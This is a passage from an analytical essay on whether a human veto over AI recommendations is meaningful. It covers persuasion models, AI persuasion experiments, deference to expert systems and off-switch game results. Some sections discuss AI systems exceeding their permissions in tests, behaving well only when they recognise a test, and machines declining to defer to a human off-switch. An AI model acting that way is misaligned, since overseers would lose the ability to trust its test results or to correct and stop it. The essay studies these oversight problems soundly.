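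This strongly supports the view that an approver can be reduced to a formality, but it doesn't show that her veto is worthless. Without it, all 100 plans would go ahead and 70 of them would be bad. Her veto blocks 40 of those and no good ones. It also forces the preparer to run an informative test. But the plans she approves bring her no net benefit, because the bad ones cancel out the good. On the line from 0 to 10, she also ends up no better off than if she had refused. In both models, her veto guarantees her only the value of the default. That may be worth a great deal when the default is safe, but it is worth very little when intruders already control the power grid.

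Greater caution only partly protects an approver. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to the losses from a wrong decision, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. But he has to offer her better evidence. If the official demanded 90% confidence, the preparer could get only about three bad plans approved along with the 30 good ones, and she would be right about 97 plans in 100. The preparer would still run the test, since 33 plans would be approved instead of none.

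An approver who actually considers both kinds of error equally bad would gain a great deal by holding to that stricter standard. But it is hard to keep to when a plan that is 60% likely to be good arrives during a crisis. An organisation could write the standard into its rules in advance, as courts do with the standard of proof.

The approver would also need to know how often bad plans pass and what share of all plans are good. If she cannot evaluate a plan, she may have to ask the adviser for its own error rates, which would leave her worse off than the judge in the model. An economist raised the model in the online discussion *Bayesian persuasion* after reading about the dangers of persuasive AI. One objection there is that defining all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

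### What happens when AI systems argue

Unlike the judge in the model, who responds only to evidence, real approvers also respond to how well somebody argues. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems already argue more persuasively than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

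The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by about four points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

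The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage apparently came from the number of claims it made, which is worrying for anyone who has to approve a briefing. AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to their sense that their partner had made things up. Knowing more about the issue protected them only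 slightly.

An organisation could, however, partly remedy this by limiting the length and speed of the AI's briefings. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about vetoes. The participants were paid survey-takers with little at stake, not officials responsible for a decision, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade them. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. That fading is more reassuring for elections than for an approval that somebody must give within twenty minutes and cannot take back.

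### Why an empty veto may be worse than none

Critics argue that an empty veto does harm, partly because the person holding it gets blamed when something fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person in a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

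One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

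Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that attention focused on them instead of on the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes, and the regulators who had tolerated poor maintenance.

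The operators at Three Mile Island had more control than the grid official, since they could work the pumps themselves. If she approves the software's plan and patients die in a blacked-out hospital, the log will contain her name, the time and the word "approved". It may contain nothing about the substations plan that the software never showed her. Three Mile Island is a single accident and cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that investigators can know about a system's faults and still focus their account on the person.

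An empty veto can also lead people to adopt a dangerous system. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight do this and also shift blame to the reviewer. Suppose a ministry would never let software cut power to a region by itself, but agrees once the supplier adds a screen where an official can approve or reject each recommendation. If the official approves every one, the ministry has bought the system it would have refused, except that each decision takes slightly longer. The promise of a human decision has also made people less likely to ask for proof that the software works.

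The buttons have done real damage if the ministry would have rejected the software without them. If it would have installed the software anyway, with no human involved, they have made matters no worse, except perhaps for the official who takes the blame.

### If the preparer wants what the approver wants

Both models assume that the preparer and the approver have different aims. If their aims are the same, the results change. A preparer who also wants 5 will propose 5, whatever the default. One who wants only good plans to go ahead will choose a perfect test, and the official will approve the 30 good plans and refuse the other 70. She still depends entirely on the preparer, but this doesn't lead her to any wrong decisions.

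The preparer's and approver's aims need not match exactly. If the preparer wants 6, the outcome is 6 whether the default is 4 or 1, so even a bad default leaves the approver only one point from what she wants. But Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer aims can lead the preparer to reveal less.

Even a preparer with good aims can make mistakes, however, and an approver who lacks the knowledge behind a plan may be unable to find them. She also has to know that the preparer's aims are good. Suppose she wants 5 but cannot read the proposals, so she cannot tell a preparer who shares her aim and proposes 5 from one who does not and proposes 10. If the default is 4, refusing leaves her one point from what she wants, while approving leaves her five points away if their aims differ. On average, she does better to approve only if she is more than 80% sure that their aims match. If the default is 1,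 she only needs to be more than 20% sure.

Her decision then depends on how far she trusts the adviser and how bad the default is, and she can't learn either by rereading the plan. Wiener had reached a similar conclusion when he advised people to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. An approver with good evidence of that purpose has less need of a veto.

### If the approver has a second source

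An independent check should help an approver who doubts the preparer, but the persuasion model suggests that a weak check may not. With the same 100 plans, a checker that never rejects a good plan and catches half of the bad ones would catch 15 of the 30 bad plans that pass the preparer's test. The official would then judge 85 plans correctly instead of 70.

That improvement disappears if the preparer has advance information about the checker and loosens its own test so that 60 of the 70 bad plans pass instead of 30. The checker catches 30 of those, leaving 30 good plans and 30 bad ones. The official approves all 60 that remain and is again right about 70 plans.

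The preparer can cancel out the checker in this way only if the checker catches at most four-sevenths (about 57%) of bad plans. Above that level, the preparer runs out of bad plans to let through. With a checker that catches 80%, the official approves the 30 good plans and at most 14 bad ones, so she judges at least 86 correctly. If the system outperforms every human specialist, a checker that good would probably have to be another AI system.

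This calculation assumes that the checker's errors are unrelated to those of the preparer's test, which would be false if the checker worked from the preparer's summary. It also assumes that the preparer knows how good the checker is. Without that knowledge, the preparer cannot adjust its test so precisely, which is a reason to make some checks unannounced.

A second source could also help the approver judge where a proposal lies on the line. Lupia (1992) models voters who know the status quo better than the new proposal and are unsure what the agenda setter wants, but who may have credible endorsements to go by. If someone the approver trusts can tell her whether a proposal is better than a default of 4, the preparer can no longer pass off 10 as 6, but it can still propose 6 and she will still accept.

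She can get closer to 5 only if somebody else can also make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal note that voters who face a single agenda setter cannot hold out for a better offer, and they leave open how much power the setter would keep if it had a competitor. That would probably depend on what the competitor wanted. A second preparer who also wanted 10 would have little reason to offer her anything better than 6.

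## The case for following the better judge

An approver who trusts her adviser's aims still has to decide what to do when a recommendation looks wrong to her. If the adviser is much more reliable than she is, she will usually be wrong less often if she follows the recommendation than if she gives it a lot of weight and her own opinion a little, even though that compromise seems sensible.

### Why a second opinion can lower accuracy

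Philosophers call this the track-record argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it in his work on political authority, and others later applied it to belief, according to *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022).

Suppose the grid official and her software each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular login came from an intruder. The software gets 95 right, she gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, the only ones where her opinion can make a difference, and the software will be right on 19 of those. If she always follows it, she gets 95 right. If she goes with her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no insight into which half to choose, she gets only 87 or 88.

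In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on a question, not just be added to them, a view philosophers call preemption. She allows that even an inanimate object such as a GPS system can be an authority, so the argument can apply to software whether or not it has beliefs. The authority must be substantially more reliable than the person deferring to it. Jäger notes that people would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

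Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, thinks a very confident layperson may sometimes be right to trust herself over an expert. Suppose the official feels certain in five of the 23 disagreements and is right in three of them. If she overrules the software in those five, she gets 96 answers right, one more than by following it. But she is right in only four of the 23 disagreements, so this works only if her certainty picks out most of the software's mistakes. If she cannot evaluate its recommendations, she has little reason to expect that.

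In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption without relying on track records. He imagines a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events need not be either simultaneous or non-simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein knew about such experience and had already taken it into account. If she sets her experience against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the judgement of the person who weighed it best.

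Grundmann also denies that a strong impression of falsehood is enough to reject an expert's judgement. If someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and held it at an even height all the way round, it would be 1.9 metres off the ground. Most people guess that the gap would be almost nothing. A recommendation to cut off a region where nothing seems to be wrong could likewise look absurd and be correct.

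His argument, however, applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is drawing on reasons from outside the field, or that equally rational people could reach different answers from the same evidence. Grave decisions will often fail to meet these conditions. For example, a recommendation to black out two million homes combines a forecast with a view about how much hardship is acceptable, and being the best forecaster would not make the software an authority on acceptable hardship.

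### When to stop following an AI system

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds the track-record argument especially attractive for AI because some systems in narrow fields are more accurate than human experts, never get tired and face no social or economic pressure. The companies that sell these systems do face such pressure, though, and may pass it on through the systems' design.

Lange nevertheless rejects preemption because he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to it more serious. First, authorities do not know everything. A system with an excellent record may lack a fact that its user knows, and the record encourages her to assume that the system's output already accounts for it. Second, people who rely on a bad authority may never find out that it is bad. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI system gives fewer such signs and may also select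 what its users read. Third, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it.

The objection about missing facts damages the track-record argument most, because it concerns accuracy. The doctor does lose understanding by following the system, but she may still misdiagnose fewer patients, which a patient would probably prefer.

Lange's alternative is to treat an AI system's output as one reason among others. In practice, he would have people follow a system with a proven advantage unless at least one of these conditions holds:

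1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's account is closer to preemption than his description of it suggests. Under both his account and Grundmann's, a user who feels uneasy but can point to none of the four conditions should follow the system. Lange and Grundmann disagree more about why she should follow it than about when.

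The grid official could apply much of this list without understanding the attack. She could look up which kinds of attack the suppliers had tested the software on, and whether its earlier recommendations had turned out well. She would have more trouble finding a comparable authority that disagreed, because it would have to be another AI system.

She might also have information that the software lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and went to his plane without explaining. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered his pupil's reasons, which may have been good.

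Suppose the official knows that a hospital's backup generator is away for repair and that no database records this. Lange suggests telling the system this and asking it for an updated assessment, which combines her knowledge with its greater skill. This is better than simply refusing the recommendation, since the generator may matter less than she thinks. Asking again takes time, but much less than learning to judge the plan herself.

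Lange's first condition is more troublesome in an emergency. An attack unlike any before it is probably outside the field in which people validated the software, so under his rule the official should not defer to it. But Lange is writing about beliefs, which a person can leave open, whereas within twenty minutes the region will either be connected or not. If the official rejects the software's advice, she has to accept the default or rely on her own judgement, and she is no better prepared than the software for a new kind of attack.

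Lange thinks few current AI systems easily meet his requirements, which are sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Medical imaging systems come close when they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a procedure for questioning odd results. He adds that experts who always defer to the better judge may gradually lose the skills they would need to notice when it fails.

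### What a veto is worth as a filter

The track-record argument assumes that every mistake is equally bad. The philosopher Arnon Keren pointed out that a person who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgement, which gives up the chance of a true belief but avoids a false one. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that the person does best to follow the expert in this as well. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

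A reviewer should refuse more often if a bad action would do far more harm than a good one would do good. Her veto then works as a filter, and we can calculate its value with simple algebra. Let q be the share of recommendations that are good. Carrying out a good recommendation gains G compared with the default, and carrying out a bad one loses L. Refusing leaves the default in place, so its value is 0. The reviewer vetoes a share d of the bad recommendations and a share f of the good ones.

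If she approves everything, the average result is qG − (1 − q)L. Vetoing bad recommendations saves (1 − q)dL, and vetoing good ones costs qfG. Compared with approving everything, her veto therefore adds:

(1 − q)dL − qfG

This is positive only if:

d/f > qG / ((1 − q)L)

The left side measures how well the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The right side compares the total gain that good recommendations could bring with the total loss that bad ones could cause. The right side rises as the adviser improves, so a better adviser requires a reviewer who is better at telling the two apart.

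The table shows the average result per recommendation under each policy, assuming G is 1 and a hypothetical reviewer vetoes 10% of bad recommendations and 4% of good ones.

| Good recommendations (q) | Loss from a bad one (L) | Approve everything | Let her veto | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | −4.00 | −3.54 | 0 |

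When 99% of recommendations are good, the veto adds about 0.01 per recommendation. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are bad, and the person with the veto stops ten of them, which prevents a loss of 500. She also blocks 396 good ones, which loses 396, so the net gain is 104.

If the adviser improves to 99.9% accuracy, the same reviewer does harm. Only ten recommendations in 10,000 are now bad, and she stops one of them, preventing a loss of 50. She still blocks about 400 good ones, so her veto makes outcomes worse by about 0.035 per recommendation on balance. Following the better judge is right in this case, even though the reviewer is more than twice as likely to veto a bad recommendation as a good one.

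If a bad recommendation loses 5,000, her veto is valuable again. In every 10,000 recommendations, she stops one bad one, which saves 5,000, while her vetoing still loses only about 400, so she adds about 0.46 per recommendation. But the other nine bad ones go ahead and lose 45,000, far more than all the good ones gain. The arrangement still loses about 3.5 per recommendation, so refusing everything would be better. A ministry that asked only whether human review improved the results would keep a system it should switch off.

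None of these arrangements should include a reviewer who vetoes good and bad recommendations at the same rate. If she refuses a random tenth of them, her vetoes leave nine-tenths of the gain from a worthwhile system or nine-tenths of the loss from a harmful one. She would do better to approve everything if the system is worthwhile and refuse everything if it is harmful.

Even a reviewer with some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones is useful only when the share of good recommendations falls within a certain range. If L is 50, the reviewer in the table does better than both approving everything and refusing everything only when between about 97.9% and 99.2% of recommendations are good. Below that range she should refuse everything, and above it she should approve everything. For a reviewer who caught 80% of bad recommendations and blocked 5% of good ones, the range would be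 much wider, from about 91% to 99.9%.

These figures assume that she catches large and small errors equally often. Her veto is worth more if she mainly catches the most harmful plans, such as one that cuts power to every hospital, and less if the worst plans are the hardest to recognise. The veto is also worth less if the default is bad, because L includes only the harm beyond that default.

An organisation can set different policies for different kinds of recommendations from the same system. It could let routine ones go ahead without review, assign its best reviewers to those where they can tell good recommendations from bad well enough, and refuse to use the system where a single mistake would outweigh thousands of successes. This would require experimental estimates of d and f, and some idea of q.

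### When people override a correct machine

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They cite this as an example of the harm that can come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

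The US Navy's own 1988 investigation supports a narrower account. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The crew acted on these false reports although Aegis had given them correct data, but they did not reject a recommendation to hold fire, because Aegis had not made one.

On either account, 290 people would probably have lived if the crew had relied on what the system recorded. This is a strong example of a human making a worse judgement than a machine, though one disaster cannot show how often this happens. It is a weaker argument against a veto, because the crew did harm by firing on their own judgement, and a person with only a veto cannot start an attack.

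A veto can still cause deaths, for example if an official rejects a correct warning to evacuate, but the harm may be harder to see. Kahn and colleagues cite research that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. A reviewer who worries about blame may therefore refuse too much. Her organisation may also underestimate f, since a good plan that never went ahead leaves no accident to investigate.

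### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

A person who cannot evaluate a recommendation may still be able to evaluate its source. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, how qualified assessors rate them, what interests or biases they have, and their track records.

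Arguments are probably the least useful of these when the adviser is an AI system. A novice can notice that only one side has answered an objection, but she may be unable to tell whether the answer is true. AI systems already out-argue elite debaters, and people are almost unable to tell when these systems are misleading them, so the official should not put much trust in a briefing just because it is convincing.

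Agreement among advisers helps only if they reached their conclusions independently. Ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and so may two different models trained on the same data. Outside assessors can test a system in ways that its users cannot, if they have access to it and are free to publish what they find. The statisticians who wanted to examine the British exam algorithm had neither access nor the freedom to publish.

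People who know nothing about a technical question can often still find evidence about the interests of those advising on it. The official can ask who built the software, whether the supplier earns more when she approves its recommendations, and who bears the consequences if they go wrong. From the answers she can learn whether the supplier had a reason to make the software overstate threats, though not whether the northern region is really under attack.

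A track record is the most useful evidence, because people can often check predictions they could never have made. In Grundmann's example, only an astronomer can calculate when a comet will return, but a layperson can see it just as well when it does. After enough correct predictions, the layperson has good reason to trust the astronomer without knowing any astronomy.

Grundmann also describes grounds on which someone can reject an expert's judgement without taking a view on the expert's subject. Other experts may disagree, the expert may have made a logical mistake, or the judgement may conflict with what another discipline has established. The official might notice that the software's plan needs the same repair crew in two cities at once, or ask an engineer whether the plan requires more current than a cable can carry. These checks would catch some bad plans, though a system that outperforms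 human specialists should make few mistakes of this kind.

People who judge the adviser may also refuse a whole system instead of a single recommendation. For example, a company could shelve a model it was about to release if the model sometimes took unauthorised actions in internal tests.

A decision of this kind does not require anyone to evaluate the advice the model would have given. Testers need only establish what the model had permission to do and whether it did something else, which can be much easier than judging whether its work was good. A company can also take weeks to decide and keep using its older models if it refuses the new one, whereas the grid official has twenty minutes and doing nothing is dangerous.

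Refusing to use a system means losing its good recommendations along with the bad ones. In the first two rows of the table, refusal would discard a useful system. But it is the right choice in the last row, where a reviewer who vetoed individual recommendations could reduce the losses by only about a ninth. A government that wants human control over very dangerous decisions may therefore gain more from choosing carefully which systems to use than from having an official approve each recommendation.

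### When there is no track record

Following the better judge requires knowing who that is, and the evidence becomes harder to collect as the stakes rise. With G at 1 and L at 5,000, following every recommendation is better than refusing them all only if fewer than about one in 5,000 is bad. Being 95% confident that an adviser's error rate is that low would require about 15,000 independent cases without a single bad recommendation. A medical imaging system could build that record within a few years, because hospitals take many scans and often learn later what was wrong with the patient.

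Nobody could do this for nuclear war, because no nuclear-armed country has ever had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. An adviser could build a valuable record of recognising false alarms, but that record would not show how well the adviser would judge a real attack or an enemy's likely response. Exercises can supply more cases, but they reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. An adviser that had learned from General Butler's monthly exercises would have met almost nothing but enormous attacks.

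A record from ordinary use can also mislead when someone is trying to defeat the system. The weather does not change in response to good forecasts, but intruders can study the grid software and look for an attack that it handles badly. Its future cases may then be much harder than the ones in its record.

The calculation of 15,000 cases also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that could tell the difference might behave well only during tests, and more tests of the same kind would not expose this. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or check systems already in use, but a more capable system may also be better at recognising a test.

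A failed test is stronger evidence for refusing a system than a passed test is for following it. If a model exceeds its permissions when testers are watching, its users have good reason to expect the same or worse when nobody is. A company that shelves a model after such a failure has better evidence for its decision than it would have for trusting the model after clean results.

Grundmann accepts that when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak, a layperson's own reasons still carry some weight alongside that person's word. A president advised by untested software would therefore have some right to rely on her own judgement. But she would have no track record in nuclear war either, and doubting the software would not make her judgement more accurate.

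## The case that the power to refuse matters without understanding

Even if a president's judgement about nuclear war is no better than her software's advice, she may have good reasons to keep the power to refuse that advice. She has to answer to the people who would bear the consequences, and her sense of what they want may be more accurate than the software's estimate. She may also know that she can safely wait, or that waiting would give other people time to object. She can have all these reasons without understanding the plan the software recommends, though each applies only under certain conditions.

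### Answering to the people affected

Many people would object to a computer sentencing someone to prison, even if its sentences were fairer than a judge's. They think only someone who has to answer for the decision may take away a person's freedom or life. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, argue that a machine should never control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced it is.

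A signature alone does not meet this demand. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but not in control. They set two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow. It gave good results because most of the wolf photographs showed snow, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Grid software with a good record could have the same kind of flaw.

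Suppose a hospital in the northern region has patients on ventilators and no backup power. If the software accounts for such hospitals, its plan will change whether or not the official understands it. Otherwise, the plan will change only if she notices the hospital and refuses. An approver who cannot follow the technical reasoning can therefore still improve tracking, but only by refusing when she sees a reason against the plan.

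Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where this fails because a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

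The grid official could meet the tracing condition without understanding why the software recommended a particular plan. She would need to know how the software had performed against similar attacks and what a blackout would do to the region. Learning this is much easier than judging the plan, unless the attack is of a new kind.

But neither condition requires a veto. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a future weapon could remain under meaningful control without anyone approving each attack, if the people who deployed it understood it and restricted its use. They doubt that commanders could do this today. Among other things, a general would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the laws of war on that battlefield, whether the enemy could take control of it, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. On this account, the person who chose to use the system matters at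 least as much as the person who approves its recommendations.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) sets a higher standard, arguing that a public decision is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it. He argues that relying on algorithms makes both harder. By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them.

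Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. He thinks that when a government uses a system to coerce people, knowing its purpose is not enough. Citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it relies on, if not every detail. By this standard, the official's signature would not make a blackout legitimate, because all she could tell the public is that the software is usually right.

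He also doubts that human review can solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to interpret the system, and if a few experts can, the public will depend on them without being able to question them effectively either.

But Danaher counts good outcomes as well as comprehension towards legitimacy, and accepts that algorithms might catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges his argument more directly. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense.

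A defender of the veto could instead argue that if software owes nobody an explanation, that is a reason to put someone who does between it and the public. The official could explain why she trusted the software, what she knew about the alternatives and why she did not refuse. She could not explain why the plan was the best one, so whoever chose the software should have to answer for choosing it. If she was not really free to refuse, her signature would only shift the blame to her.

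### Knowing what is wanted

A person may know best what she wants even if she does not know how to achieve it. A patient with throat cancer cannot design her own operation, but she knows whether she would accept a shorter life to keep her voice.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth an amount U that only the human knows.

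If the human is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking her therefore never does worse than acting at once or switching off, and it does better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Asking yields 0.6, because the human allows every good action and stops every bad one.

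If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows only a share 1 − e of the good actions and lets through a share e of the bad ones. Asking now yields:

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

This is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. When gains and losses are equal, the human has to be wrong less often than the proposals are, so if 90% of the machine's proposals are good, e has to be below 0.1.

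Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem even if something were wrong with the car's driving.

They also derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Asking beats the machine's next best choice by:

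σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her ability to allow better actions more often than worse ones. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the switch worked at random. For an official who vetoes a random tenth of recommendations, π′ is zero, so asking her can only do harm.

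The human in this model knows what the action is worth to her, but the grid official knows only which outcomes she wants, so she has to rely on somebody's description of what the plan will do. Suppose she correctly judges whether a described outcome is good 95% of the time, and the description is right on that point 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, she makes the right choice in 77% of cases, including the 1% in which she misjudges a false description and gets the right answer by accident. Her e is 0.23, which is low enough for asking to be worthwhile in the example with a 0.6 chance of a good action.

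If the descriptions were right only half the time, she would do no better than a coin toss, however well she knew what the public wanted. In that example, the descriptions have to be right at least 61% of the time for her to do better than acting at once. This supports a veto for someone who knows the goals well, as long as she can get a fairly reliable account of a plan's effects. It gives little support when the only account comes from a system she has reason to distrust.

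The model also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the human. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons a machine might still not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

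Designers cannot solve the problem by making a machine doubt everything, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine with too little confidence becomes ineffective, and that it loses more effectiveness when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a machine with exactly the human's aims may do better by sometimes not asking the human.

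In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions and knows which one, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
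|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because +3 and −5 average −1. Someone with version 2.0 should approve, because −1 and +5 average +2. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. A person with version 1.0 still refuses whenever it asks, which prevents the crash and its loss of 5, but her refusal no longer blocks the code that would have worked. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Asking every time is worse because the person has to answer without knowing which code the assistant has, even though nobody in this example is irrational or has bad aims.

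However, if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than letting the assistant decide when to ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational human without any loss. They also prove that a machine never needs to ask if it already knows everything the human knows.

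This is a reason to keep the veto and improve what the person learns before using it. But the proof assumes she can make full use of any information the machine gives her. A person can easily use a message about two versions of an operating system, but the grid official could not judge her plan even with every log file.

In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, telling the human more about her own computer leads the assistant to ask her less often in the best arrangement. The average payoff still rises from 1 to 4/3, so how often a machine asks is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

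A machine that asks selectively can also convey information by asking. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. There is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, in which case the action is worth −840 on average to the operator. Otherwise it is worth +430. Only the robot can detect the fault. Each time it asks the operator, it incurs a penalty of 100.

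On the odds alone, she would approve the action, because it is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average. If a rule made the robot ask about every such action, she would learn nothing from being asked, approve each time, and average 49 − 100 = −51. If instead it asked only when it had found a fault, and she knew this, she could use her veto well without knowing anything about shelves. She would refuse whenever it asked, and the average would be 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271.

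A ministry that requires a signature on every recommendation may therefore lose a useful warning. It could keep the warning by having the software mark its least certain recommendations. In Tong's example, though, the robot has to recognise a dangerous shelf before it can prompt the operator, and it will not do so if it wrongly classifies the shelf as safe with high confidence.

For this reason, the results do not show that machines should decide when to consult people. Suppose a machine estimates that its action is 95% likely to be good, with a gain or loss of 1 as before, and the human errs 20% of the time. By that estimate, acting at once yields an average of 0.9 and consulting the human yields 0.75, so the machine acts. If the true probability is 60%, acting yields 0.2 and consulting the human would have yielded 0.4. A compulsory veto gains 0.2 if the machine is overconfident in this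 way and loses 0.15 if the estimate is correct, so it is worth having if the chance of overconfidence is above about 43%.

That threshold is high, but it falls quickly as the possible harm grows. If a bad action loses ten times as much as a good one gains, asking is better by 0.66 to 0.45, even if the machine's confidence is justified.

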